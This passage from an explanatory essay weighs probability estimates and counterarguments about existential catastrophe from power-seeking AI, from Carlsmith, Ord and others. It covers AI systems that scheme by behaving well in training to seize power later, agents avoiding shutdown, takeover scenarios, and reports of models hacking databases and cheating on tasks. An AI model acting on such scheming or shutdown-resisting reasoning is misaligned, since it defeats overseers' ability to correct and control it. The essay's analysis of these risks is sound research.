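| Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 30% | 65% |

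Some low estimates depended heavily on when the technology would arrive. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build such AI by 2070, and his overall estimate of catastrophe was 2%. If he had been certain people could build it, his other answers would have implied about 17%. The same change would raise Aschenbrenner's estimate only to 2% and Garfinkel's to just over 1%, because they had other reasons for optimism. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to train AI systems not to seek power. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures with the help of cybersecurity, control over computing power, and other AI systems. He also thought the values of any AI that escaped correction might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human values. Rapid progress since 2021 is therefore a good reason to raise an estimate like Wallace's, but a much weaker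 reason to raise the other two.

Kokotajlo expected the technology by about 2030. He saw many ways the world might get no useful warning, and he thought people would respond badly even if they got one. An anonymous reviewer shared his pessimism about what would follow a trillion-dollar disaster, putting the chance of disempowerment at 90% if one occurred. But the reviewer gave such a disaster only a 10% chance, because they expected smaller accidents to teach people to be careful. The reviewer's overall estimate was 2%.

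The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the arrival of the technology, the incentives and the difficulty of alignment. Their medians imply a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, close to his 14%. They disagreed mainly about whether humanity would permanently lose power if such a disaster happened, which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%.

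They also gave only a 40% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that this is largely a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to people chosen for their forecasting. But this disagreement accounts for little of the gap, since using his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Their answers to other questions are hard to reconcile. When asked directly for the chance that all six premises would prove true, they gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. They also gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%. The extra 130 years may explain why this is higher than 1%. But they had also given an 80% chance that people could build Carlsmith's kind of AI by 2070, twice the chance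 they gave AGI. The two definitions differ, though Carlsmith left open whether they differ enough to explain this gap.

He said the exercise had changed his mind somewhat but not greatly. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. Still, he accepted that if higher forecasts would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried. He did not give a new figure.

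### Whether a chain of steps gives too low an answer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was the reviewer who gave the 77% estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned". But he and Lifland thought its structure leads people to underestimate the risk.

One problem is that the result depends on the number of steps. Someone who knew nothing about a subject and answered 50% every time would get 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. People who know more may still hesitate to say 99% because it sounds overconfident. If they go no higher than 90% on each of six steps, their result can't exceed about 53%.

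People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 20% chance in the competent world and an 80% chance in the incompetent one. Somebody who doesn't know which world this is might answer 50% to each and get 12.5%. The true chance is

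(0.2³ + 0.8³) ÷ 2 = 26%.

To get this by multiplying, they would have to answer 50%, then 68%, then 76%, because each failure makes it more likely that the world is incompetent. Similarly, in Carlsmith's argument, a trillion-dollar disaster would show that people had ignored earlier warnings, which makes a good response less likely.

Lifland also objected that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to think about whether one system, or one group of systems, would get out of control. But if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. He thought people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody would release an AI capable of disempowering it, much as players of a strategy board game often aim for a position from which they are very likely to win.

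Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, and that his report could have said so more clearly. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He also pointed out that some events do require many things to go wrong, and that this can be hard to see in an argument with few premises. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew the longer version's result.

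A better test is to compare the product of people's answers for each step with their direct estimate of the overall risk. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%, although the product of the medians need not match the median of the individual forecasters' products. In a survey by Bates, described below, the average answers multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. In all three cases the direct estimate was higher, as Soares and Lifland would expect. Some of the difference may come from catastrophes that don't fit the steps, and direct estimates also have errors.

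Even a fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's original 5% only to about 25%. Soares also multiplied probabilities, but reached a much higher estimate of 77%. He gave an 85% chance that the technology would arrive in time, a 95% chance that alignment would be as hard as the argument requires, and a 95% chance of catastrophe after that. He disagreed with Carlsmith mainly because he expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that people would fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard. He also doubted there would be much warning, since he expected few systems to be capable enough to cause a major disaster yet weak enough for people to stop.

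### Bates's simulation

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, argued that multiplication can also overstate the risk. Most people multiply their best guess for each step, but they are very unsure of those guesses. According to Bates, accounting for that uncertainty shows that the risk is probably much lower than the usual figures.

The method comes from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why humans have seen no aliens. Scott Alexander explained its central idea with a coin toss. Suppose God creates ten billion alien civilisations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average number is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

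Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the chance of each step to catastrophe after somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the picks. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, an average that gives great weight to very small numbers, was 1.6%, which Bates gave as the best estimate.

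The results cluster near zero because high probabilities for some steps cannot make up for a low probability for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged.

But 1.6% is the wrong number for anyone deciding how worried to be. Suppose a traveller must board one of two aircraft without knowing which is which. One has a 50% chance of crashing and the other 0.01%. The geometric mean of the two risks is 0.7%, but the traveller's chance of being in a crash is 25%, which is the ordinary mean. Bates's simulation barely changes the ordinary mean of the AI risk estimates, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the steps are independent. Using the ordinary mean therefore returns the estimate to 18.7%. Bates conceded that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and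 wanted readers to pay more attention to the spread of results.

The spread matters for research because if the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which. Bates recommended studying whether people could contain a misaligned AI, because in the simulation that step was the best single indicator of whether the risk was low or high. The self-described experts also differed most from the other respondents on this step. On average, they gave such an AI a 76% chance of disempowering humanity, against 57% for the whole group.

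The simulation also pairs one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, as if the two were unrelated. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. In the example of competent and incompetent worlds, ignoring the correlation halved the estimate. Carlsmith's reviewers did not mix their answers this way, but their overall estimates were also lopsided, with a median of 3% and a mean of 17%. So the lopsidedness is probably real, but it shows how much people disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

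### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In June 2025 the blogger Liam Robins put his p(doom) at 3.38%. He raised it to 8% during a podcast debate hosted by Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. A year later, Robins (2026) more than doubled it again in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, though little of that increase came from the steps themselves.

He took the steps from a list by Shapira of claims that would each save humanity if true, such as that AGI is far off or that intelligence makes a mind good. In 2026 Robins gave a 94% chance that superintelligence would arrive. He then multiplied this by the chances that it would be physically dangerous (99%), that intelligence would not make it good (85%), that it would try to conquer the universe (75%) and that nobody would have found a way to align it (80%):

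94% × 99% × 85% × 75% × 80% ≈ 47.5%

He gave a 70% chance that people would then fail to stop it, and a 99% chance that it would not spare them. This brought the risk from misaligned AI to 32.9%. He gave another 46.6% chance that superintelligence would arrive but not try to take over. He thought a fifth of those futures would go badly anyway, for example because a tyrant controlled the AI. This added 9.3%, for a total of 42.2%, which he called his "inside view". Because the calculation includes more than one path to disaster, it partly avoids Lifland's complaint about Carlsmith's.

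The inside view had been 37.5% in 2025, but Robins thought that was far too high. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried too:

37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 3.38%

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, which measure the strength of evidence. But he multiplied the probability by them, when he should have multiplied the odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1, and multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%. A reader pointed out that Robins's method could never give an answer above 9%, even if every step to doom were certain.

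In 2026 Robins dropped two of the adjustments. Most failed prophets of doom had been cranks or religious zealots, he argued, whereas leading experts were now giving the warnings. He also no longer believed that developers would stop if they saw a serious danger, and many of them had begun to speak publicly about existential risk. He still trusted superforecasters, whose median forecast in a 2026 survey was 0.88%, and gave their figure a weight of 60%:

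0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

If he had kept the 2025 adjustments, his new inside view would have produced 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from how he combined his own view with other people's rather than from new evidence about the steps. AI systems had hacked into databases and taken other actions that they admitted were wrong, which made him less hopeful that intelligence leads to goodness. But such incidents had also alarmed companies and governments, so he raised his estimate of the chance that people would stop a dangerous AI, from 20% to 30%.

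Although the superforecasters get most of the weight, their number hardly affects the result. If they had said zero, Robins would still have arrived at 16.9%. He could instead have averaged log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, which makes very small probabilities count for more. His own odds were 0.731 to 1 and the superforecasters' were 0.00888 to 1. With the same weights, the combined odds are

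0.731⁰·⁴ × 0.00888⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.052,

a probability of about 5%. Robins acknowledged that he could have averaged this way, and that his choice of weight was largely arbitrary.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense for someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that their own model is right and a 60% chance that the superforecasters are. Averaging the log-odds is more natural for someone who treats both figures as imperfect measurements of the same risk. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of three and a half, and the two figures alone don't show which method is correct.

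The two figures measure different risks. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050. A disaster that killed 800 million people would count even if civilisation recovered completely. Robins estimated the chance of a permanently bad outcome, which could include a lasting tyranny in which few people died. The choice of outcome can change an estimate considerably. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who commented on the 2025 essay, put his own p(doom) at 20–30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%. Robins had no figure from the 2026 superforecasters for the outcome he was trying to predict, so he could not use either way of averaging to work out how far they disagreed with him.

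## Objections to the case for AI catastrophe from inside the movement

Carlsmith and Robins put numbers on an argument that others had made years earlier, mainly Bostrom in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky in his essays. Some of its most careful critics are people who work on AI risk themselves. In outline, the argument is:

1. People will build AI systems that are far more capable than humans and act as agents, choosing their actions to bring about particular outcomes.
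2. Developers will not know how to give these agents goals that humans would endorse, and most other goals would be disastrous if a superhuman agent pursued them.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so the agents will try to gain it and to stop anyone from switching them off.
4. Because they are more capable than humans, they will succeed, and humanity will permanently lose control.

### Step 1: capable agents

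Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, had already raised several doubts in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He objected to the "brain in a box" picture of progress, which older writers often took for granted. In this picture, AI stays narrow and fairly unimportant for years, and then, within a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as clever as a person at everything.

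Garfinkel found it more plausible that AI would take over tasks gradually. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other powerful systems would exist. Researchers would probably see small failures before large ones and have time to work on them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives some historical support for gradual progress. Single advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress have been rare in technology, and the group found the arguments for treating AGI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively wrong.

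Garfinkel acknowledged that the sooner AGI arrives, the more abrupt progress has to be. Progress has been fast since 2020, but companies have released a series of chatbots and the public has seen them fail in small ways, which looks more like the gradual development he described than the "brain in a box" scenario. He also mentioned a proposal by his colleague Eric Drexler that specialised systems might continue to do most of the work. This has held up less well, because companies now use general-purpose language models for many tasks that once needed separate programs. Gradual progress helps only if people respond to it. Garfinkel gave the example of climate change, which governments foresaw but still have not dealt with adequately.

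Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also distinguishes two senses of "agent", a system that maximises some quantity and one that merely tends to produce a result. A system that maximised Walmart's profits would have a reason to seize anything that could raise them, and might build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains. One that behaved like a good Walmart executive would make forecasts and plans without manipulating anyone's brain. Grace thinks companies may prefer the second kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

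A reader replied that competition would work against this, because an AI told to make as much money as possible would earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Grace had also described a possible future in which most customers wanted systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which only turn a request into text or a picture. That now looks unlikely, since companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Her distinction still matters, because an agent can finish a week's programming without any goal beyond the program.

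### Step 2: goals that miss what humans want

Earlier writers tended to treat making AI capable and giving it good goals as separate projects, and on that view alignment researchers had to finish before somebody built a superintelligence. Garfinkel thinks the two are entangled. Suppose a developer trains a house-cleaning robot and rewards it only for removing dust. It will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to reach the dust inside. Nobody would want this robot, and the developer can't build a better one without a better way to teach it what people want from a cleaner. So a lack of progress on alignment would delay the release of capable systems.

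The history of chatbots partly supports him. A raw language model only continues the text it receives. Companies turned such models into useful assistants by training them on people's judgements of their answers, a method that alignment researchers had helped develop.

Garfinkel grants that this does not remove the danger. A bad cleaning robot does obvious damage, but an AI that plans cities might have goals that are nearly right, and its developers might not notice the flaw until people had followed its plans. Today's models that cheat to finish a task are a mild example, since their goals are good enough for companies to sell them but not quite what anyone intended.

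Grace argues that a small mismatch between an AI's values and human ones need not be fatal, since humans' values also differ from one another. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. An AI whose goals left out boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but an AI that has learned from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. She thinks leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

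*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that AI values could differ from human values more than people commonly acknowledge. One reason for concern is that producing a typical face is easier than finding the best of all possible outcomes. An example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates this, although the paper uses it to argue against the danger. One program at a hospital generates plans for an operation, and another has learned from past cases which plans lead to malpractice suits. The hospital always uses the plan with the lowest predicted risk of a suit. If the first program generates enough plans, the chosen plan may have the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. The system would then treat no patients, although Belrose and Pope point out that it is not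 plotting to take over the hospital.

Many writers have argued that a superintelligence would probably have goals that lead to human extinction, because very few of the goals it could have would leave humans alive. Garfinkel pointed out that the same reasoning fails for ordinary products. An aircraft with 100 windows has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of open and closed windows, yet people build aircraft with the one combination in which every window is closed.

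Belrose and Pope attack a more specific version of the argument, about AI systems that *scheme*, meaning that they behave well in training only to gain power later. Carlsmith had argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific one. In that sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that training could produce.

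Belrose and Pope reply that if counting the possible outcomes of training showed that AIs were likely to scheme, it would also show that neural networks should only ever memorise. In one experiment, a network was trained on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to answer them all while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways give nonsense on new problems, yet the network learned to add. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that only memorised, doing almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided these networks, though they often lay close to the good one it found. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

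A reader pointed out a weakness in comparing scheming to memorising. A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, but a capable schemer would get them right, because giving the right answers in training helps it achieve whatever goal it has. Good test results are therefore strong evidence against memorising but much weaker evidence against scheming.

Carlsmith replied with an example about Bob, who eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Anyone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he recently chose golf over the cinema, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that estimate much. But Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about which goals training favours would quickly outweigh any count of possible goals. He added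 that his p(doom) would change in an important way if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus.

In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that the share of possible goals that are dangerous depends on how one divides them up. It compared this to a puzzle about how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one third if "random" means choosing the line's two ends at random, one half if it means choosing a point along a radius, and one quarter if it means choosing the line's midpoint.

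A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possible goals. The post's author replied that of all the possible DNA that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs. The author still accepted that counting possible goals provides some evidence. It gives people a reason to be unsure what goals an AI will have, but to be confident that those goals will be bad, they need to know what training selects for.

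### Step 3: power as a means to almost any goal

In his 2026 paper on power-seeking, Thorstad argues that people often confuse two claims, that power would help with many goals and that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

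Thorstad doesn't think misalignment is enough to show that an AI would disempower humanity. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of doing so, or care about something else so much that it outweighed that harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everybody tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

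This shows that AI systems no longer need a precise formula to understand such a request, though many older thought experiments assumed they would. But it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have little reason to say so, and Robins had noticed that AI systems sometimes do things they admit are wrong.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They define power roughly as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and prove that states with more options give an agent more power for most ways of assigning rewards. Being switched off leaves no options, so agents will tend to avoid it. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If each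 is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the agent will do best by staying on nine times out of ten.

Thorstad changes the example by replacing the "off" state with a large group of harmless states he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, the same reasoning gives a 90 in 99 (91%) chance that the agent will choose to go there. In that case, developers could make AI safe just by offering it Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would recognize that the 90 states are much the same, counting states cannot predict what the agent will want.

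He also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent from other possible rewards. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible value systems that favour some crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has proved AI systems in general would seek catastrophic amounts of power. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* misaligned systems do so and that people fail to stop them. If companies build many kinds of powerful agent, the danger would remain even if most of them obeyed the law.

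Grace adds that even an agent with no scruples would have to consider how hard it is to take over. Controlling the universe would help her find romance, all else equal, but it is so difficult that she never plans to try. An AI might find taking over far easier than she would, partly because it could survive without human civilisation. She thinks the usual argument doesn't settle the empirical question of how much easier. She also notes that many goals are short-term. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources. A reader replied that a short deadline would be less reassuring if AI could do in a year what takes humans far longer.

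### Step 4: loss of control

Grace disputes the common argument that a more intelligent AI would rule over humans just as humans, being more intelligent, rule over other animals. She thinks it misunderstands where human power comes from. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean because his society has saved up knowledge for thousands of years. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a whole country.

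AI systems might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust. If owners kept everything their AI systems earned, the systems would not become powerful by working in the economy. Grace notes that intelligence does not guarantee power among humans either.

She accepts that AI would probably be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. The strongest reply builds on this. Companies can run thousands of copies of the same system, so the right comparison may be between a human society and a society of AI systems. Whether such a society could take over would depend on how much work it could do and how much of that work served the systems' own goals.

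The case for catastrophe also depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an earlier paper by Thorstad gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. Chipmakers kept improving chips at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only by putting vastly more money and labour into research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold by one estimate. Progress could also slow if any one necessary ingredient, such as computing power or data storage, was hard to improve. But the estimate comes from a period when humans did the research, and AI could enormously increase the amount of research labour.

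Grace's broadest objection is that the argument would also apply to companies. Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end civilisation. A defender might say that companies are safer because they consist of humans or are not very coherent. Grace replies that the original argument should then mention these differences and show that they matter enough. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

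### Yudkowsky and Soares against the moderates

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On this view, estimates like Carlsmith's and Ord's are far too low. The book compares training to evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the connection between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up caring about to be just as loose and unpredictable. They also think developers must succeed on the first critical try, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

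MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1–40%, and would rather pursue every useful safety measure at once than rely entirely on a ban. He thinks the comparison with evolution fairly illustrates that training can go wrong, but is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison, since developers can shape training deliberately. Christiano thinks breeders who carefully selected humans for friendliness would quite likely get friendly humans, and that the process might fail only at abilities very far beyond today's.

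*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described MacAskill as optimistic that the people who built superintelligence would use it wisely. He replied in the comments that he definitely disagreed, and that he expects humanity to ruin the future even if alignment goes well. He also gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems would improve their own software far more than he expects. So he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the future is in danger, but disagrees with them about how likely misaligned AI is to take over.

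In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. She has since said that she thinks the book's scenario still depends on a radical leap, in which an AI overnight gains the ability and desire to escape and can take over the world within months. Garfinkel had made a similar objection to the "brain in a box" scenario five years before. A defender of the book replied that Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they can learn enough, because the good behaviour of an AI with no real chance of seizing power is poor evidence of what it would do if it had one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* calls her review disappointing, but credits Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford with a reasonable job of criticising the book without losing sight of the big picture.

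In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith also criticises one of the book's central arguments. His plan is to control AI systems' motivations and options well enough that people can safely use the systems' labour. This is a more modest aim than building an AI that could be trusted with the whole future, and a system with rather alien values might still achieve it.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an extended metaphor and offering no theory that data could refute. This is a good reason to reject their near-certainty. It is also a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that a superintelligence would be safe, since nobody has a well-tested theory of how one would acquire its goals.

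### Two contests for changing funders' minds

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which spent FTX money on longtermist causes, offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI risk. It put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI at 15%, assuming somebody developed AGI by 2070. Persuading the fund to move this estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned before they could judge the entries.

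Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and awarded six prizes worth $225,000. It rewarded essays that might inform its views and did not tie the prizes to a particular change in its estimates. Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to suddenly become much more capable and escape its training. The other went to the economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. They argued that if investors expected explosive growth or extinction soon, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be much higher than they were. Bates's essay won a third prize.

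Most winners of Open Philanthropy's essay contest argued that the danger from AI was smaller or further away than many longtermists thought. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was willing to pay for criticism, but the contest gave no evidence that criticism would change how it spent its money. It said its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and it announced no change in its estimates.

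### How the movement forms its views

Garfinkel was uneasy that, in 2020, the detailed case for an AI accident on an existential scale consisted largely of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. He had more sympathy for some newer arguments, but many of them had been made only in a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have been comfortable using these to justify millions of dollars of spending or large numbers of career changes, both of which were already happening. He still wanted the field to grow, because he thought the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them.

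He also described how the arguments escaped scrutiny. Many machine-learning researchers found them unconvincing, but hardly any wrote down exactly where the reasoning failed. After *Superintelligence* convinced him, he found it easy to dismiss these critics because they had not engaged with the details. He still thinks it irresponsible to publish an attack on the argument without studying it first. But busy people who suspect an argument is wrong usually spend their time on other things, which leaves believers to develop it. Bates gave a similar explanation for why the self-described experts in his survey were more worried than the others, saying that few people would work to become experts on a danger they did not take seriously.

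In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, argued more broadly that the field depended too heavily on one "techno-utopian" approach, which combines longtermism with the hope that technology will let humanity reach an enormous potential. Since few people share this outlook, they wanted the field to include a wider range of views and make decisions more democratically. They reported that some colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing, and that people had worried the paper would cost them and their institutes funding.

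Longtermist institutions have also supported their critics. Open Philanthropy published Carlsmith's report alongside reviews that disagreed with it, and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to the movement, promoted Thorstad's work. Outright suppression is therefore unlikely to explain why so many longtermists are worried. But researchers might avoid sceptical projects even without pressure if only a few funders could pay for their next project.

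The people who judge these arguments can also be the ones who judge grant applications. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander recalls that a year earlier, while helping to award AI safety grants, he asked Yudkowsky and Soares's institute why he should fund it. The institute answered that it had "moral clarity", whereas he describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused.

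Deferring to well-informed people is often sensible, but it can make a consensus look stronger than it is. If ten people adopt Ord's estimate of one in ten because they trust him, there are eleven matching estimates but only one assessment of the evidence. Deference can also make people too optimistic if many of them rely on the same sceptical forecasters.

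## Published estimates by individual longtermists

Longtermists have had most reason to defer to Ord's estimate of one in ten, because *The Precipice* also gave figures for all the other large risks and nobody else had produced a set nearly as complete. Many others have published estimates of the danger from AI, and a few have done so more than once, which gives some evidence of whether they have become more worried.

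### Ord's one in ten

Ord thought there was a roughly even chance that people would build AI more intelligent than themselves within a century. If they did, he gave a one in five chance that humanity would not survive and stay in charge of its future, according to AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list last updated in December 2023. Together these give

50% × 20% = 10%.

Ord's argument has two steps, compared with six in Carlsmith's, so Ord combines his views on alignment, warnings and human responses in a single estimate of one in five.

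Ord also gave a one in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, one in 30 from dangers nobody has foreseen, and one in 50 from other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage got one in 1,000 each. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 82%.

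That leaves a total risk of about 18%, close to the one in six that Ord published. AI accounts for more than half of it. The figures assume that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the risks. In an interview that year, Ord said the total would be about one in three if people continued to mostly ignore them.

Toby Ord warned that his numbers showed only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, which he put at one in ten, that means anything from about 3% to 30%. Michael Aird, then a researcher at the existential risk research group Convergence Analysis, thought even this sounded remarkably certain. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), he suggested that people might remain unsure of the order of magnitude after years of study. For AI, most of the room for error is on the low side, because the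 risk could be a hundred times lower than one in ten but cannot be more than ten times higher.

Aird also could not tell what Ord meant by "unaligned AI". Ord wrote mostly about an AI that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. His one-in-ten estimate might cover all three dangers, or only the seizure of control if he thought the others negligible or had not estimated them.

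In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that he had rounded his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". Rounding this way turns every best guess between about 3.2% and 32% into 10%. A change from 5% to 20% would therefore leave the published number the same, even though the value of AI safety work to people alive today would have quadrupled.

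Ord saw no clear direction because some developments since his book pointed to lower risk and others to higher risk. When he wrote it, the leading AI systems learned to win games by trial and error and had no information about human values. Language models were not agents in that sense, and their training text included a vast amount about what people care about. The remaining problem was to make them act on it. They might also level off near human ability, since they learned from human writing. But they needed so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories now depended on large companies that wanted products quickly. Microsoft and Google had begun to race each other, which Ord feared would lead to riskier releases and make it harder to stop in an emergency. Governments, however, had started to take the danger seriously. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had signed a declaration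 on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States and Britain had set up safety institutes.

In the November 2025 podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative" than it had been in 2020. He thought newer training methods had made language models behave more like agents again. He described four dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, takeover by people using AI, extinction through weapons AI helped someone build, and a gradual loss of control as AI systems earned more of the world's money. He did not know which was worst. If his one-in-ten estimate covers only takeover by misaligned AI, and the other three dangers are about as likely, his total for AI should be well above one in ten.

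Ord was also more specific about timing in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded that July, where he put the median date for transformative AI at 2038. By this he meant AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, at a time when science and technology were advancing at least twice as fast as before. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred, which leaves at least a 10% chance that such AI will not arrive within a century. Combining a 90% chance of arrival with his one-in-five estimate from 2020 gives 18%, which is nearly double the original estimate but would still round to one in ten. The 18% isn't Ord's own figure, and he may also have changed his mind about the one in five.

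### Who has become more worried

The table lists people who have given at least two dated estimates, or in Ord's case an estimate and a later review of it. Most of the numbers come from AI Impacts or a database that Aird started in 2020. Christiano's 22% comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

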